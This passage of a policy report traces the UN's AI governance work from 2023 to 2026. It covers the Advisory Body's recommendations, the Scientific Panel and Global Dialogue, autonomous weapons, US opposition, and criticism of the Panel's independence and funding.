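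These critics were partly arguing against positions Guterres had taken in June and July. The Carnegie paper cites his support for an agency like the IAEA, and a later paper from Brookings still names him, along with three founders of OpenAI, as a leading advocate of centralisation. He did not propose an agency at Bletchley Park. The "conversation" he asked for there is compatible with nearly everything Kerry and his colleagues had recommended in February, but his talk of global oversight and of a body at the centre of a network is harder to reconcile with those recommendations.

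### Seven countries and 118

The Advisory Body's best evidence for a UN role was its finding that 118 countries were party to none of the seven prominent AI initiatives it examined outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them. Most of the 118 were developing countries, according to the United Nations. The figures appeared in both the leaked draft and the final version that September.

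The first number is not very informative. Kerry identified the seven countries as the members of the G7, and any sample that includes a G7 agreement must give a figure of seven or fewer. The second number is more informative, since 118 is about three-fifths of the UN's membership. But it leaves out the UN's own instruments, as the Advisory Body acknowledged in a footnote. UNESCO's members had all adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, before the United States rejoined. The Advisory Body's rapporteurs omitted the footnote's qualification in an article for The Philippine Star (2024) and wrongly wrote that 118 countries were party to "no AI governance framework at all".

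Kerry replied that the G7 countries had led because AI was most advanced there, and that small, like-minded groups had moved faster and achieved more than 193 countries could. He cited the EU's legislation, the work of American agencies and the first scientific report from Bengio's panel as evidence. The report fits his argument poorly, because China and many developing countries had also agreed to support it. He added that the count left out other ways of taking part, and named 19 countries of the Global South that had joined at least one of the main efforts. Only three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in Africa.

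Speed is a good argument about testing models, which few governments can do, but a weaker answer to people who will live with the results and have no say. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese member of the Advisory Body, described their position in UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024). He said foreign companies own most of the data that Africans generate and could impose their products across the continent, leaving no room for local ones. He also feared that companies would use Africa to test combinations of AI and biotechnology that nobody there could supervise. He said that no subject was taboo in the Advisory Body and that Africa needed a voice in it.

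Researchers also made a strategic argument for including these countries. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote before the summit that it would appeal only to a narrow set of countries, while China was already working with developing ones on AI governance. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, from the British research organisation GovAI, warned that Western countries would leave a vacuum for rival coalitions to fill if they shut others out.

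The summits that began at Bletchley Park have grown without the UN in charge. According to Research ICT Africa, 88 countries signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in 2026, about three times as many as signed in 2023. That supports Kerry's view that a small group can widen later. But Nalwoga, writing for an African digital-policy organisation, counted only 11 African countries among its endorsers.

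## What the UN built afterwards, December 2023 to December 2026

The Advisory Body met its first deadline, publishing an interim report on 21 December 2023 with five guiding principles and seven functions for the international governance of AI. The UN's press release for the launch, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), presented the functions as tasks for a "potential institution". These ranged from scanning the horizon for new risks to emergency response and compliance with agreed norms.

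The fifth principle was that governance should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments that states had already made, which was close to what Guterres had argued at Bletchley Park. Both also lacked detail. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* says that all five principles are very general and would need to be more specific before the UN could act on them.

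The members then consulted more than 500 experts in 18 sessions on particular subjects, and about 350 answered a survey on risk, according to the United Nations. The final report came out in September 2024, a few days before the Summit of the Future, and made seven recommendations. In a video message, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, Guterres said he fully supported the recommendations.

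The seven did not include an international agency for AI, which Guterres had favoured in June 2023. The members had considered one and decided against it for the time being. They instead proposed a small office in the UN Secretariat to act as "glue" between the other six projects. They called monitoring, verification and enforcement "harder functions" that the world might need if the risks became more acute. Kerry had called the leaked draft a "superstructure", but the proposed office would have no power over anyone.

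### What member states kept

The Advisory Body could only make recommendations. Governments made their first decision on 22 September 2024, when leaders at the summit adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus and undertook to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance. When Guterres launched that dialogue in New York a year later, he called the Compact "the first universal agreement on AI governance". It is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind any state.

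Member states needed another eleven months to agree on the details. According to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel and have more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations.

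The outcome was a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created the Scientific Panel, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research each year. It also created the Global Dialogue, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others that lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion. Both bodies must keep to civilian uses of AI. The resolution imposes no duties on AI developers or on the governments that regulate them.

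The Assembly had trimmed the Advisory Body's design. The experts had wanted two dialogues a year, one focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. They had also wanted governments to voluntarily share news at these meetings of serious AI incidents that their own agencies could not handle. The resolution does not mention incidents. This was probably the most damaging cut, because incident reports were the part of the seven recommendations closest to the monitoring that Guterres had spoken of in July 2023.

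The Assembly also provided no new money for either body, so the Secretary-General has to support both from existing resources. States, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily.

| Recommendation, September 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created in August 2025; preliminary report in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Created in August 2025 as a yearly meeting; first held in July 2026 |
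| Network to develop AI skills and capacity | More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | In July 2026 Guterres was about to send recommendations to the General Assembly |
| AI office in the Secretariat | Not in the 2025 resolution; Guterres's technology envoy coordinates support for the Panel |
| Exchange for AI standards | Not in the 2025 resolution |
| Framework for AI training data | Not in the 2025 resolution |

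### Bengio's two reports

Meanwhile, Yoshua Bengio continued work on the State of the Science report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions and not harm people, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He listed loss of control, malicious use and the concentration of power among the risks.

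More than 2,600 people applied to join the Scientific Panel. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

Bengio leads two international reviews of AI research, neither of which is supposed to recommend policies. The safety report covers general-purpose AI and its risks, while the Panel has to cover the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI, including its use in farming, schools and culture.

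The two bodies also choose their people differently. For the safety report, Britain picked the chair and other governments nominated his advisers. The Panel's members come from every region, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation, and they answer to a body in which every UN member has a vote. Governments can comment on the Panel's work up to twice a year, but the resolution doesn't give them the right to approve the text. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, approve its summaries for policymakers line by line.

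The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after it first met. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, so the UN had at least answered the complaint that such a panel would be too slow. Oweke cautions that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review, which makes the results harder to attack.

Launching the report, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew (United Nations, 2026). The members also said that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. They warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards.

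The Panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, so Guterres made the political recommendation himself. In his *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he called the Panel's report a "downpayment" and told governments not to wait. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

### The Geneva speech

Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It was the "sustained, structured conversation" he had asked for at Bletchley Park, open to every country but without the power to adopt rules.

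Guterres had become more specific about safety since 2023, when he referred to "frameworks" without defining them. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports that he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody.

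He also asked companies to accept particular duties, which he had not done in 2023. Under his proposed AI Child Safety Pledge, a company would have to:

- test any system that children can reach for dangers specific to them, with independent oversight;
- prevent its AI from generating sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any that appear;
- make the system stop and connect a child in distress to human support.

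These are clear enough for an engineer to work with, unlike most of what he had said at Bletchley Park. But companies can decline to sign a pledge, and he did not say who would provide the independent oversight.

Guterres now had a partial answer to the question of how poorer countries would get access to AI. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share skills, UN News reported. A Global Fund for AI would help pay for training, data and computing power. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

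The fund still did not exist nearly two years after the Advisory Body proposed it. Even if it were well funded, it might not give countries much control. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* gives the example of a country whose own firms build its data centres but depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

His tone was darker than in the text the UN had published in 2023. He said institutions built to govern machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide", and that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which humans and machines coexist. He overstated the agreement among member states when he said 193 nations were stepping through an open door together. Five months earlier, the United States had told the General Assembly that the whole exercise was beyond the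 UN's remit.

### Autonomous weapons

Guterres left his proposed weapons treaty out of the Bletchley Park statement, but in September 2025 he again asked the Security Council for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. In Geneva he called such weapons "morally repugnant" and said international law must ban them, but he no longer mentioned a date.

Neither of the UN's new AI bodies can take up military AI, because the General Assembly confined them to civilian AI. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a General Assembly resolution of December 2024, covers only military uses. This separation made the Panel easier to agree on, but it is hard to maintain because, as Guterres pointed out in Geneva, the models and chips used in civilian AI are now also used on the battlefield.

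Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a separate treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. In July 2026 Guterres could say only that states were "already at the discussion table". That left little chance of a treaty before his term ended, and only the member states could conclude one.

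### American opposition

The United States did not try to stop the Panel at first. At the General Assembly meeting of 26 August 2025, it let the resolution on AI pass by consensus, though it demanded a vote on another resolution and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

A month later the US representative told the Security Council that his country would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He also called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. Bengio had briefed the Council on such risks at the same meeting.

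In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the Panel's members. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

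The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote.

Much of the American objection is to powers the UN does not have, since neither a panel that summarises research nor a two-day meeting can regulate anyone. American hostility still matters a great deal, because many of the leading developers are American companies and any common baseline for frontier systems would need US government support.

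The American government has also shown that a single state can have power over AI that no UN body has. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that in June 2026 the US commerce department issued an export-control directive that compelled Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, and that the suspension lasted 18 days. They object that the decision was left to executive discretion, with no process set out in law.

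### Doubts about the new bodies

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called the new arrangements a "symbolic triumph" but "mostly powerless". It raised concerns about funding, the rivalry between the United States and China, and the lack of any means of enforcement. It nevertheless said the Dialogue could produce norms that influence governments without binding them. This is a reasonable hope, although it depends on the larger powers taking part in good faith.

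Later criticism has focused on whether the Panel is independent. Oweke noted that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. He also thought the founding resolution, which does not explain how the Panel should set its rules of procedure, was vague because governments could not agree on more. In February, Britain had asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

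A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues found in Tech Policy Press that the report did not explain how members had settled disagreements. The Panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. It did not disclose the amounts, the conditions or the members' interests. Dignum, a co-author of the article, had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, so was not hostile to the idea.

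They also asked why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and much less to the everyday harms of existing systems. They said this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. If they are right, the UN has partly reproduced the Bletchley agenda that its process was meant to broaden. But the report does cover human rights, jobs, culture and child safety, and a panel can justifiably give one risk more space if it explains why.

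Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold those people responsible. He acknowledged that the Panel's report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The definition will matter more if governments copy it into their laws.

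The UN's main argument for the members' independence is that they serve in a personal capacity. In March, Guterres told them that they were independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN, and that safeguards on conflicts of interest supported this (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts when nominated and throughout their term, but it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

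The Panel's staffing is also less separate from the UN's own policy work than this suggests. Tucker and colleagues said the Panel's secretariat sat within the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, while Oweke wrote that governments had been unwilling to place it there. Guterres said in March that his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, would coordinate the secretariat and that two other UN agencies would help to staff it, which partly explains the difference.

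In September the British newspaper Byline Times reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding. But publishing the members' declarations of interest would take the UN very little effort, and other scientific bodies, such as the European Medicines Agency, already publish theirs.

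### The next Dialogue and the next Secretary-General

The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Its co-chairs will then try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke expected that review to take place between October 2027 and August 2028. Member states could use it to give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on a legal instrument, or close both bodies down.

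Guterres will not be in charge by then, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council had not agreed on a successor after its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, had the most support, with 11 of the 15 members in favour. But two of the four against her were permanent members, who can veto a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes in favour and only one permanent member against her. Rafael Grossi had seven in favour and eight against. He runs the IAEA, the agency Guterres had first suggested as a model for AI.
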